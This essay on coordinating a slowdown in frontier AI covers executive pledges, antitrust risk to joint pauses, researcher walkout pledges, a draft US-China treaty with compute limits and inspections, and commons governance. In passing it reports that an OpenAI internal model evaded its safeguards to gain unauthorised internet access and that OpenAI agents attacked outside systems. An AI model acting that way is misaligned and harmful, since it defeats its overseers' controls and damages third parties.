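The heads of rival companies responded quickly to the September essay. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told staff that a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs was possible. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that within hours of the essay Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, wrote only "Dario is right." *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as more cautious.

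From these statements, everyone learned at once that the heads of several leading companies were at least open to slowing down. That helps in an assurance game, but only Altman's promise about evaluators committed anyone to a specific action. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter and started a new AI company a few months later. Goertzel thinks Amodei's slowdown was designed to fail, as the title of his essay suggests.

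OpenAI's slowdown shows why statements by chief executives are hard to rely on. Heath reported a pause in August. Lotz, linking to OpenAI's November statement, describes a delay in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. These may be the same pause or two different ones. A rival that wanted to match OpenAI's restraint would need to know which, and when training resumed.

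Grech reports that President Trump rejected the proposal two days after Amodei published it and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". On 29 September, however, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

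The companies signed together, so each could see what the others had agreed to. But the Accord carries no penalties. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that it is only "morally binding", though Congress might turn it into law later. The journalist Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Its main provisions are about how companies supervise their work, and a company could follow them all while still developing AI as fast as it can.

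Amodei has more faith in competition for a good reputation, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but thinks the overall strategy is a bad trade-off. Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it leads, but staying ahead pushes them to go faster. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so rivals that copied them would still not be safe. Amodei accepts that leading speeds up the field, but argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

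### When a pause looks like a cartel

A binding agreement to pause might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

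A company that pauses on its own takes little legal risk, since this kind of antitrust violation requires an agreement. A contract among developers is the riskiest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Separate contracts between each developer and a mutual auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

A pause becomes more credible as it becomes more like a formal agreement, with companies signing a commitment, reporting failed tests, submitting to checks and punishing anyone who cheats. But a prosecutor could use each of these features as evidence of an unlawful agreement. Alaga and Schuett also advise companies not to retaliate against developers that don't join, which rules out anything like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

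Companies couldn't count on safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside any transaction. But even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years fighting lawsuits that could end in triple damages.

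This partly answers David Sacks, who asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. A company can slow down alone without permission, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they have done so, but companies may need permission for a binding deal with each other. Sacks still has a point, because antitrust law doesn't stop any company from adopting a 90-day waiting period instead of a 14-day one.

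The government could reduce the legal risk through guidance or legislation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests the agencies explain when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits instead of condemning it automatically. Guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Congress could offer firmer protection by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei's proposed legislation would similarly block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

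### Pledges by researchers and marchers

Individuals could try to slow AI development without waiting for their employers. Under a proposal from May 2026, AI researchers would promise to walk out if at least *N* researchers at every leading company made the same promise. This is an assurance contract with a separate threshold for each company. With a single threshold for the total across all companies, most of the signers might come from the most safety-minded company, and their walkout would mainly help its rivals.

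The separate thresholds make success less likely. Suppose each of four companies independently has a 70% chance of reaching *N*. The chance that all four do is only 24%. If the walkout needed only three companies, its chance of going ahead would rise to 65%, but the fourth company could then keep working with all its staff. Managers could also block the whole walkout by persuading enough researchers at one company not to sign.

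An organiser would have to confirm that each signer worked where they claimed to. Without checks, outsiders could add false names, and the genuine signers might walk out almost alone. But checking requires evidence such as a staff card or a message from a work account, and an employer who got hold of the list could dismiss everyone on it. Like Free Our Knowledge, the organiser could keep names secret until the pledge takes effect, perhaps with an independent lawyer doing the checks. Researchers would then have to trust the lawyer, and would know less about which colleagues they were joining.

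An assurance contract keeps researchers from walking out alone, but those on work visas could still have to leave the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch to a different visa or leave. Many might therefore refuse to sign, or sign and then not quit. An organiser could offer them legal help, or let them promise something smaller, such as refusing to work on one project. Colleagues could easily see who had kept their promise. The threat of a walkout may weaken over time if AI takes over more of the signers' research.

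Marching is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against building superintelligence, has a pledge to march in Washington once 100,000 people have signed up. The threshold means that signers won't travel to a protest so small that legislators could ignore it. The action is clear, anyone can join, and no company can stop the march by keeping its staff at home.

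But a signer can easily stay at home on the day, particularly if 99,999 others seem likely to go. If signers complied at the 22% to 44% rate estimated for the Free State Project, between 22,000 and 44,000 of the 100,000 would turn up. Turnout should be higher, since marching for a weekend is easier than moving to New Hampshire permanently. Even at 60% turnout, organisers who wanted 100,000 marchers would need about 167,000 signatures.

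## International agreements to slow AI

By early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to ten principles for "responsible development" of AI, according to LaCasse (2026) in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. All five companies are American, and their pledge does not bind their Chinese rivals.

A treaty can cover companies in every member country, because each government has to make its own companies comply. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, for example, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting chemicals. Companies that slow down because the law requires it also face less risk of antitrust suits. And governments can penalise countries that don't join, for example by refusing to sell them chips.

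A treaty to slow AI has to define what it limits and how to measure it. It also has to settle who inspects, who decides whether a country has cheated, and what happens if it has. AI changes quickly, so somebody needs the power to revise the limits. Countries also need to know which others must join before the treaty binds them.

### A draft built around the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty is meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

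The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would oversee a technical body of inspectors and experts. Council decisions need consensus, so either country could block one. The draft sets these limits on training:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
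| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training computation that triggers extra duties in the EU and a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they chose a low compute limit instead.

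Better algorithms would gradually weaken this limit. The team cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in December 2026 could match one that took over 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, produce better AI chips, or let developers train a model across scattered small clusters. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

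Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would require the world to give up useful AI and the United States to give up its lead. They also admit that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. But they think a race to superintelligence is more likely than their proposal to end in authoritarian rule, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the technology. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices and risks. A government that thinks extinction is far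 less likely has little reason to accept them, and the team concedes that the political will doesn't yet exist.

### Joining, cheating and leaving

Under the draft, countries outside the treaty generally couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country with no chip industry would do better to join, since members could use chips under supervision. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are similar. The draft's restrictions would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and on China, which has begun to make its own.

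The draft refers to its entry into force but doesn't specify what would trigger it. A clause modelled on the Montreal Protocol's could require ratification by the United States, China and enough other countries to cover, say, 90% of the world's AI chips. This would give both powers a veto, as Russia once had over the Kyoto Protocol, but the agreement would achieve little if either stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

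Enforcement is weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so either country could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which these inspections are modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. In a council of two, that rule would prevent a suspected country from blocking an inspection alone.

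A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could still act on its own, by imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotaging, seizing or bombing the facilities. The draft asks other members not to treat this as aggression. This is a dangerous way to enforce a rule between two nuclear powers, and a country planning to cheat might reasonably bet that its rival wouldn't dare. Routine checks would probably do more to reassure both sides. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every medium-sized training run, and each country's intelligence agencies would keep looking for secret ones.

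A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. A country that wanted to leave so it could develop AI faster would be unlikely to comply. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and went on developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### What inspectors could check

Large clusters are the easiest to find and would also reach the training limit fastest. The draft's commentary and appendix give these estimates:

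| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect such a site's waste heat and power lines. Clusters in the middle of the table are more worrying, because 1,000 hidden chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, 30 times the limit and not far short of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, which would make a complete inventory hard to compile. In their appendix, they also expect that registering the smallest covered clusters would take until the second year,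 although the treaty allows only 120 days.

Inspectors could look for violations in several places:

| What they check | What they can do now | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Follow sales records and watch the few factories that make advanced chips | Secure mechanisms on the chips to report or restrict their use |
| Data centres | Use satellite images, electricity records and visits | Finding clusters of under about 1,000 chips |
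| Workloads | Stay on site, or have the chips switched off | Confirming how chips are being used without exposing secrets |
| People | Interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | Finding small teams that work on ordinary computers |

Chips are a promising place to start because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Taiwan isn't a member of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, which could serve as a model. Secure controls built into the chips might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and visit them.

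Developers might also try to train a model on many small machines connected over the internet. The largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This is reassuring if the aim is to prevent frontier training, but less so for the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, which is 0.1% of the 10^27 that Sacks estimates for leading models.

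Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could connect them with slow cables that would let a company serve customers but not train a new model. Inspectors still wouldn't know what the existing models were working on. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less, because those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. But in November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter to the prime minister that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" (quoted in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A treaty written now would also need ways to detect or prevent that kind of research. Scher and colleagues warned that such monitoring might become impossible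 if AI advanced far enough.

The team estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Inspectors could interview these researchers and keep track of where they work. The researchers might object, and inspectors could still miss a few people testing a new idea on ordinary hardware.

Some limits on AI would be unrealistic even with better technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because states would have to let inspectors examine sensitive equipment. A treaty limited to large data centres would avoid much of this problem, though some of these centres belong to armies and intelligence agencies.

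### How far arms control is a guide

Much of the draft borrows from treaties that rivals signed despite deep distrust. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit like the draft's limit on training. Under a 1987 missile treaty, each side posted inspectors outside the other's former missile factories to check large vehicles leaving the sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and AI inspectors would need similar equipment.

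Earlier negotiators also adapted their treaties to what they could verify. The 1963 test ban allowed underground explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise begin with the largest data centres and cover smaller ones as detection improved, though this would give cheats time to hide chips.

However, Scher and colleagues point out that these precedents show only that a mechanism is possible, not that it will work for AI. The non-proliferation treaty is widely regarded as a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it. The draft says a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by that standard an AI agreement with a similar record would be a failure.

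A chip's purpose is also harder to identify than a missile's, because the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. And unlike a missile treaty, an AI treaty has to account for rapid efficiency gains, since the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third every year.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, published a different proposal in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its recommendation Plan A. The aim is to slow superintelligence until the world is ready, since the group doesn't think people can hold it off forever (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

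*Executive summary*, a blog post on the plan, describes the main steps. Countries declare their computing power and pause all new training, probably by restricting chips to running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires all frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

Plan A would have companies publish their research, whereas Scher and colleagues want to ban dangerous research or keep it contained. Publication makes it easier for outsiders to check what companies are doing. It also gives a company less reason to pay for discoveries, since its rivals can use them immediately. But anyone with hidden chips could use those discoveries too, so Plan A depends heavily on finding the chips.

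The penalty for cheating is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted messages to continue. China's data centres would be in Canada and similarly exposed. Either country could disable the other's computing power, but would have to expect the same in return.

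The polluted-lake game shows how this might deter cheating. Each country gets 10 if both cooperate, and one that cheats undetected gets 12 while the other gets 0. Suppose that after detection both countries lose their data centres and get 3 each. A country then gains by cheating, on average, only if the chance of detection is below 22%. The threat to retaliate is also believable in this example, because the victim gets 3 by retaliating and 0 by doing nothing. But a false alarm would leave each country with 3 instead of 10.

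Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, whereas a country that expected to lose its data centres might strike first. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with interests of their own.

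The threat of destruction is meant to solve another problem, which Forethought calls dry tinder. During a long slowdown, the world would keep building chips that nobody was allowed to use for frontier research. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could use them all for that research at once, and AI might advance much faster than if there had been no agreement. How much this matters depends on what one expects to happen without an agreement. Someone who thinks the present course is 99% likely to end in extinction has little to lose from a faster race, but someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a chip shortage to keep progress gradual could think Plan A would make things worse.

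*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for lacking real decision procedures. The plan details how to make computing power visible and vulnerable, but an agreement also needs a way to settle disputes short of destroying everyone's data centres. The American and Chinese governments would have to begin together, so that neither slows down alone. But if they later disagreed about whether a new model was safe to train, they would need a rule for deciding.

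### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If the United States is six months ahead and pauses for a year, China would be ahead for the second half of that year. Unless China slows down too, a pause longer than the lead only changes which country takes the risk.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and algorithms, so the group expects that China would advance more slowly if the United States halted, and estimates that it would need about a year to catch up.

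At the middle of that range, China would need twelve months to cover six months of American progress, so it would be moving at half the American speed. If the United States slowed to a quarter of its normal speed, China would gain a quarter of a month on it each month and would take two years to catch up. The actual time would be shorter, because Chinese companies could keep copying American progress.

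Racing may also protect the lead less than it seems to. The AI Futures Project doubts that American companies can keep a determined foreign state from stealing their models. If China could steal a powerful model soon after it was finished, the United States might end up further ahead by spending time on security than by spending that time improving the model.

The group therefore thinks the United States should start slowing down without waiting for a treaty, and offers the government four options:

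| Rule for American companies | Weakness the group acknowledges |
|---|---|
| Temporarily use all computing power to serve outside customers | Companies could prepare data for later training, and staff could keep making models more efficient to run |
| Use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows progress most at lower levels of ability, when extra time is less valuable |
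| Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must judge which uses count as AI research |
| Stay below a maximum risk of catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors | Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish companies it disliked |

The nine-month wait is nearly twenty times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The group considers the risk limit the best option if done well, but also the hardest to carry out. As an example, it suggests a maximum risk of about 1% a month for each of three companies, which would add up to a 40% chance of catastrophe over 17 months. The group arrived at this figure by asking what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. It puts the risk without any slowdown at 75%.

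These rules need no entry threshold, because one government can impose them. If China raced ahead, the United States could speed up again, which limits what it would lose by moving first. But the rules impose no penalty on China beyond the loss of American models to learn from. The group hopes China might slow down for its own safety, and that experience with the rules would make a later agreement easier. It expects domestic measures to gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

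Amodei's limit therefore applies to democracies acting without China, and the last step of his plan is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Until such an agreement exists, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, while speeding up work on verification. The two aims could conflict, because in Stafford and Trager's model too large a lead can rule out an agreement.

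### Britain's compact and the talks with China

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to win a wider agreement. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain could act as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

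Burnham repeated the call in Parliament on 30 November. He wants countries to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Britain's proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene.

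None of these measures would cap training or penalise a country that ignored them. The compact could still give governments a shared principle to cite, and the G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But either country could sign a statement on human control and keep interpreting it to suit itself. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, concludes that Britain needs the support of both countries.

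At their September 2026 summit, the two powers discussed a more limited step, a channel for AI incidents, and they scheduled a further dialogue for November. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. It would do little to slow a race, though, because a country could report every accident promptly and still train new models as fast as possible.

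Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to a treaty in six stages. The second stage includes secure lines between officials and advance notice of major training runs. The notice would be more useful for slowing down together, since each country would have some warning if the other sped up. Before either country could rely on these notices, they would need some independent check, such as satellite images or electricity records.

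## Why coordination mechanisms are seldom set up

Getting a group to build and adopt a mechanism that would solve its coordination problem is a second-order coordination problem. Groups often fail to solve it, even when nearly every member would welcome the result. For example, before the United States and China can exchange notices of AI training runs, somebody has to design the system, pay for verification and persuade both countries to take part. Pledge drives and decision markets require the same work.

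### Waiting for someone else to build it

A mechanism that helps everyone is a public good, so each person would like someone else to provide it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Bates raised this as an objection to theories that explain institutions by their benefits. People who free-ride on a public good should also free-ride on building the institution that would supply it.

Suppose 1,000 scholars would each gain 4 by moving together to the new journal (10 instead of 6), and organising a pledge drive costs 50. The scholars would gain 4,000 in total, but none of them would pay 50 to gain 4.

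The scholars may need a second mechanism to pay for the first, but this need not lead to an endless series of mechanisms, because the problem can shrink at each step. Twenty-five scholars could pay 2 each and still come out 2 ahead, so only 25 people have to agree instead of 1,000. If bringing them together costs one of them less than 2, that person gains by doing it, and no third mechanism is needed.

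This works only if the drive is likely to succeed. If the chance of success is 20%, each scholar's expected gain is only 0.8, so at least 63 would have to share the cost, and almost nothing would be left to reward the organizer. Even when success is certain, each of the 25 would prefer that 25 other scholars pay instead.

People may still help in ways that demand less of them. In 1989, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn described what he called hypocritical cooperation, in which people press others to contribute without contributing themselves. For example, a professor who keeps publishing in the old journals can still urge colleagues to sign.

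A general platform for such drives also has little value until many people use it. If a site has 10,000 members spread evenly over 100 academic fields, a drive for 500 signatures in one field will fail even if all 100 members in that field sign. Scholars therefore have little reason to join, and the site stays small.

### Who might pay

An entrepreneur will build a mechanism that makes a profit. Kickstarter and Groupon could grow because they keep a share of the money that passes through them. A pledge to switch journals moves no money, so its organizer can't earn a share in the same way.

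Sometimes one member gains enough to pay for everybody. A large university that expected to gain 60 from the move would pay the full cost of 50 itself, and the other members would benefit for free.

An existing institution can also do the job cheaply. A learned society already has a board, a membership list and some trust, so a drive might cost it 5 instead of 50. German universities negotiate with publishers as a group through Project DEAL, though this changes their terms with the old publishers without replacing those publishers.

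Finally, a group can begin with a task so small that it needs hardly any organisation, and use the trust it gains to attempt something larger.

### Water under Los Angeles

Martin Sustrik (2018), in *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, complains that Yudkowsky explains bad equilibria well but offers no way to fix them. As Sustrik reads Yudkowsky's book, parents can't change how hospitals feed sick newborns, but they might get a better formula from abroad for their own child. Sustrik turns to Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) for evidence that groups can do more. Ostrom studied resources that people can exhaust but can't easily fence off, such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater.

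One of Ostrom's cases is the natural reservoirs under the Los Angeles area. Rain refills them at a limited rate, and if the water falls too low, seawater seeps in and eventually ruins them. The law made this worse by basing a user's right to water on how much it was already using, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they could.

In the Raymond Basin, water producers failed to reach a voluntary settlement, so the city of Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers. The producers were pumping 38% more water than the rain replaced and had to cut their total pumping by about 28%. Nobody knew how a judge would divide the cut. Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to share it in proportion to their use, and the judge based the final ruling on that agreement.

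The lawsuit worked by changing what a producer could expect from refusing to settle. Before it, a producer who refused could go on pumping, say, 100 units. Afterwards, the producer might think the court equally likely to allow 90 units or 50. Refusing would then yield 70 units on average, while settling for a proportional cut would guarantee 72.

Agreement was harder in the neighbouring West Basin, where almost 500 parties were pumping three times as much water as the rain replaced. They took two years to agree on an interim cut and 16 years to bring the case to trial. The best estimate of the cost is $3 million, or about $6,000 per party. Spread over 50 years, as the cost of a dam would be, this came to $2.50 a year for each acre-foot (about 1.2 million litres) of water rights.

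Users of the Central Basin then copied the process. Their basin was larger and involved more parties, but they aimed for a negotiated settlement from the start and spent only about $450,000. A group can therefore solve its second-order problem much more cheaply when a similar group has already done so.

An attempt to copy this approach failed in San Bernardino County, where the litigation stopped in 1974 after a bitter political fight. Sustrik blames the lack of any forum like those in West Basin, and suggests that arguing over the rules may create the common knowledge that makes them work. This is plausible, but San Bernardino was also much bigger and may have contained several separate basins, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

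### Rules that lasted

Ostrom also studied pastures, forests and irrigation systems in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that communities had managed for centuries. The lasting arrangements tended to share eight features:

1. Clear boundaries on who belongs
2. Rules that suit local conditions
3. A say in the rules for the people who must live under them
4. Monitoring
5. Penalties that start small and rise
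6. A way to settle disputes
7. Freedom from outside interference, including by governments
8. In large systems, small groups nested within bigger ones

Many of the rules give people a selfish reason to look after one another. A Philippine irrigation association compensates its officials with plots at the far end of the canals, where they get water only if it also reaches everyone upstream. In the Swiss village of Törbel, households cut timber together, stack it in roughly equal piles and draw lots for them, so nobody gains by making one pile bigger.

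Ostrom used a simple game to show why accurate monitoring matters, and the same reasoning applies to the journal prisoner's dilemma. A scholar gets 12 for breaking a pledge and 10 for keeping it, so a fine of 3 should deter breaking it if monitoring is perfect. If the organiser fines only 80% of those who break the pledge and wrongly fines 20% of those who keep it, breaking it is worth 9.6 on average and keeping it 9.4, so scholars will break it.

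The fines in Ostrom's cases were often low enough that breaking a rule could still be profitable. Sustrik suggests that a small fine is still useful because the person fined learns that the monitoring works and that their neighbours probably aren't cheating.

### Starting with a broken gate

Farmers on the left bank of Sri Lanka's Gal Oya irrigation scheme lacked the working courts, low corruption and trust that the Californians had. The farmers upstream were mostly Sinhalese and those downstream mostly Tamil, and people talked of past murders over water. Many local irrigation officials were notorious for corruption, and the department's engineers thought the farmers couldn't use water responsibly.

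A project sent in organisers, mostly graduates from farming backgrounds, with six weeks of training. Each worked in the area served by one canal. They helped farmers form a committee to do one job, such as repairing a broken gate or clearing silt from a channel, without bringing a set of rules or founding an association themselves. Once the farmers had seen some benefit from working together, they formed a local organisation and chose, by consensus, a representative who could speak for them at larger meetings.

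Farmers began taking turns with the water, and some deliberately tried to send it downstream. Within a few months, Sinhalese and Tamil farmers were clearing channels together on the boundary between their communities, where nobody had done maintenance for years. But outsiders supplied the organisers, so the farmers didn't solve the second-order problem alone.

There are reasons to expect shared resources to be easier to manage than other inadequate equilibria, although Sustrik sees none. Farmers on a canal are a fixed group who will meet again next season, and they can see whether the water arrives. The Californians' water was running out, and a court could impose something worse on anyone who refused to settle. An academic field has no clear membership, its journals can stay expensive indefinitely, and no court will divide up the losses. Ostrom's cases are good evidence against the view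 that groups in inadequate equilibria are helplessly trapped, but they don't show how often a scattered group can escape without a court or an outside organiser.

### The search for a general tool

Since 2019, contributors to the forum series *Kickstarter for Coordinated Action* and related posts have discussed building the device that Yudkowsky's visitor described. They soon asked one another what concrete problems it could fix. Academic journals were an obvious answer, but some doubted that a website for individual scholars would be enough, because universities decide whom to hire and what to buy.

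One contributor proposed a firm of lawyers, accountants and specialists that would approach institutions directly, write assurance contracts for them, check that they complied and keep a share of the savings. If 50 universities each saved $2 million a year, a 5% share would bring in $5 million. But the firm would have to spend heavily before earning anything, and its income might depend on one or two deals a year. Others pointed out that specialists who understood journals would be little use for a hospital problem, so each new deal would cost nearly as much as the last. They thought a determined philanthropist might be more likely to found such a firm than an investor.

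Whoever ran the tool would also need public trust, which Yudkowsky's visitor called essential. A new organiser has no track record and can't build one until people take part.

A tool that worked might also do harm. It would work as well for a mob or a price-fixing cartel as for a group of scholars, and people might commit to sacrifices they later regretted. If an opponent used fake accounts to trigger a pledge, the real signers might lose trust in later pledge drives. Organisers could reduce these risks by limiting how much anyone can pledge and checking identities, for example through a state login service like New Zealand's RealMe.

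Making coordination easier may at first help the wrong side. Suppose campaigning over a coal plant takes $20 worth of effort per person, and closing the plant would gain each household $10 but lose each worker there $10,000. Only the workers would campaign. A tool that cut the effort to $15 would make campaigning easier for the workers, but the households wouldn't join in until the effort fell below $10.

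### People who would lose by it

Some people who appear to support a change may not want it to happen. A professor's standing may rest on publishing in famous journals, or refereeing for them, and would fall if committees adopted another measure of quality. Such a professor can complain about the journals in public, blame the lack of coordination and do nothing to help. To an outsider, this professor looks just like one who is waiting for assurance that others will change too. Offering both an assurance contract would help to tell them apart, since the professor who doesn't want the change would probably find a reason not to sign.

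Decision markets have a similar problem, because the people who must approve one are often those it would overrule. If a market raised the share of a department's projects that succeed from 60% to 70%, the company's owners would gain, but the head of the department would lose some control and might look foolish after disagreeing with the market when it was right. This may be one reason companies have dropped prediction markets that were accurate.

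The losses from slowing AI would spread much further. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A slowdown could therefore hurt the savings of many people who have no say in AI development.

### A request for tools

Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas already lying around. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked outside computer systems, employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers thought the tools for dealing with this crisis were still missing.

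They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. Society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

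The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but they did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day shows where they worked:

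| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

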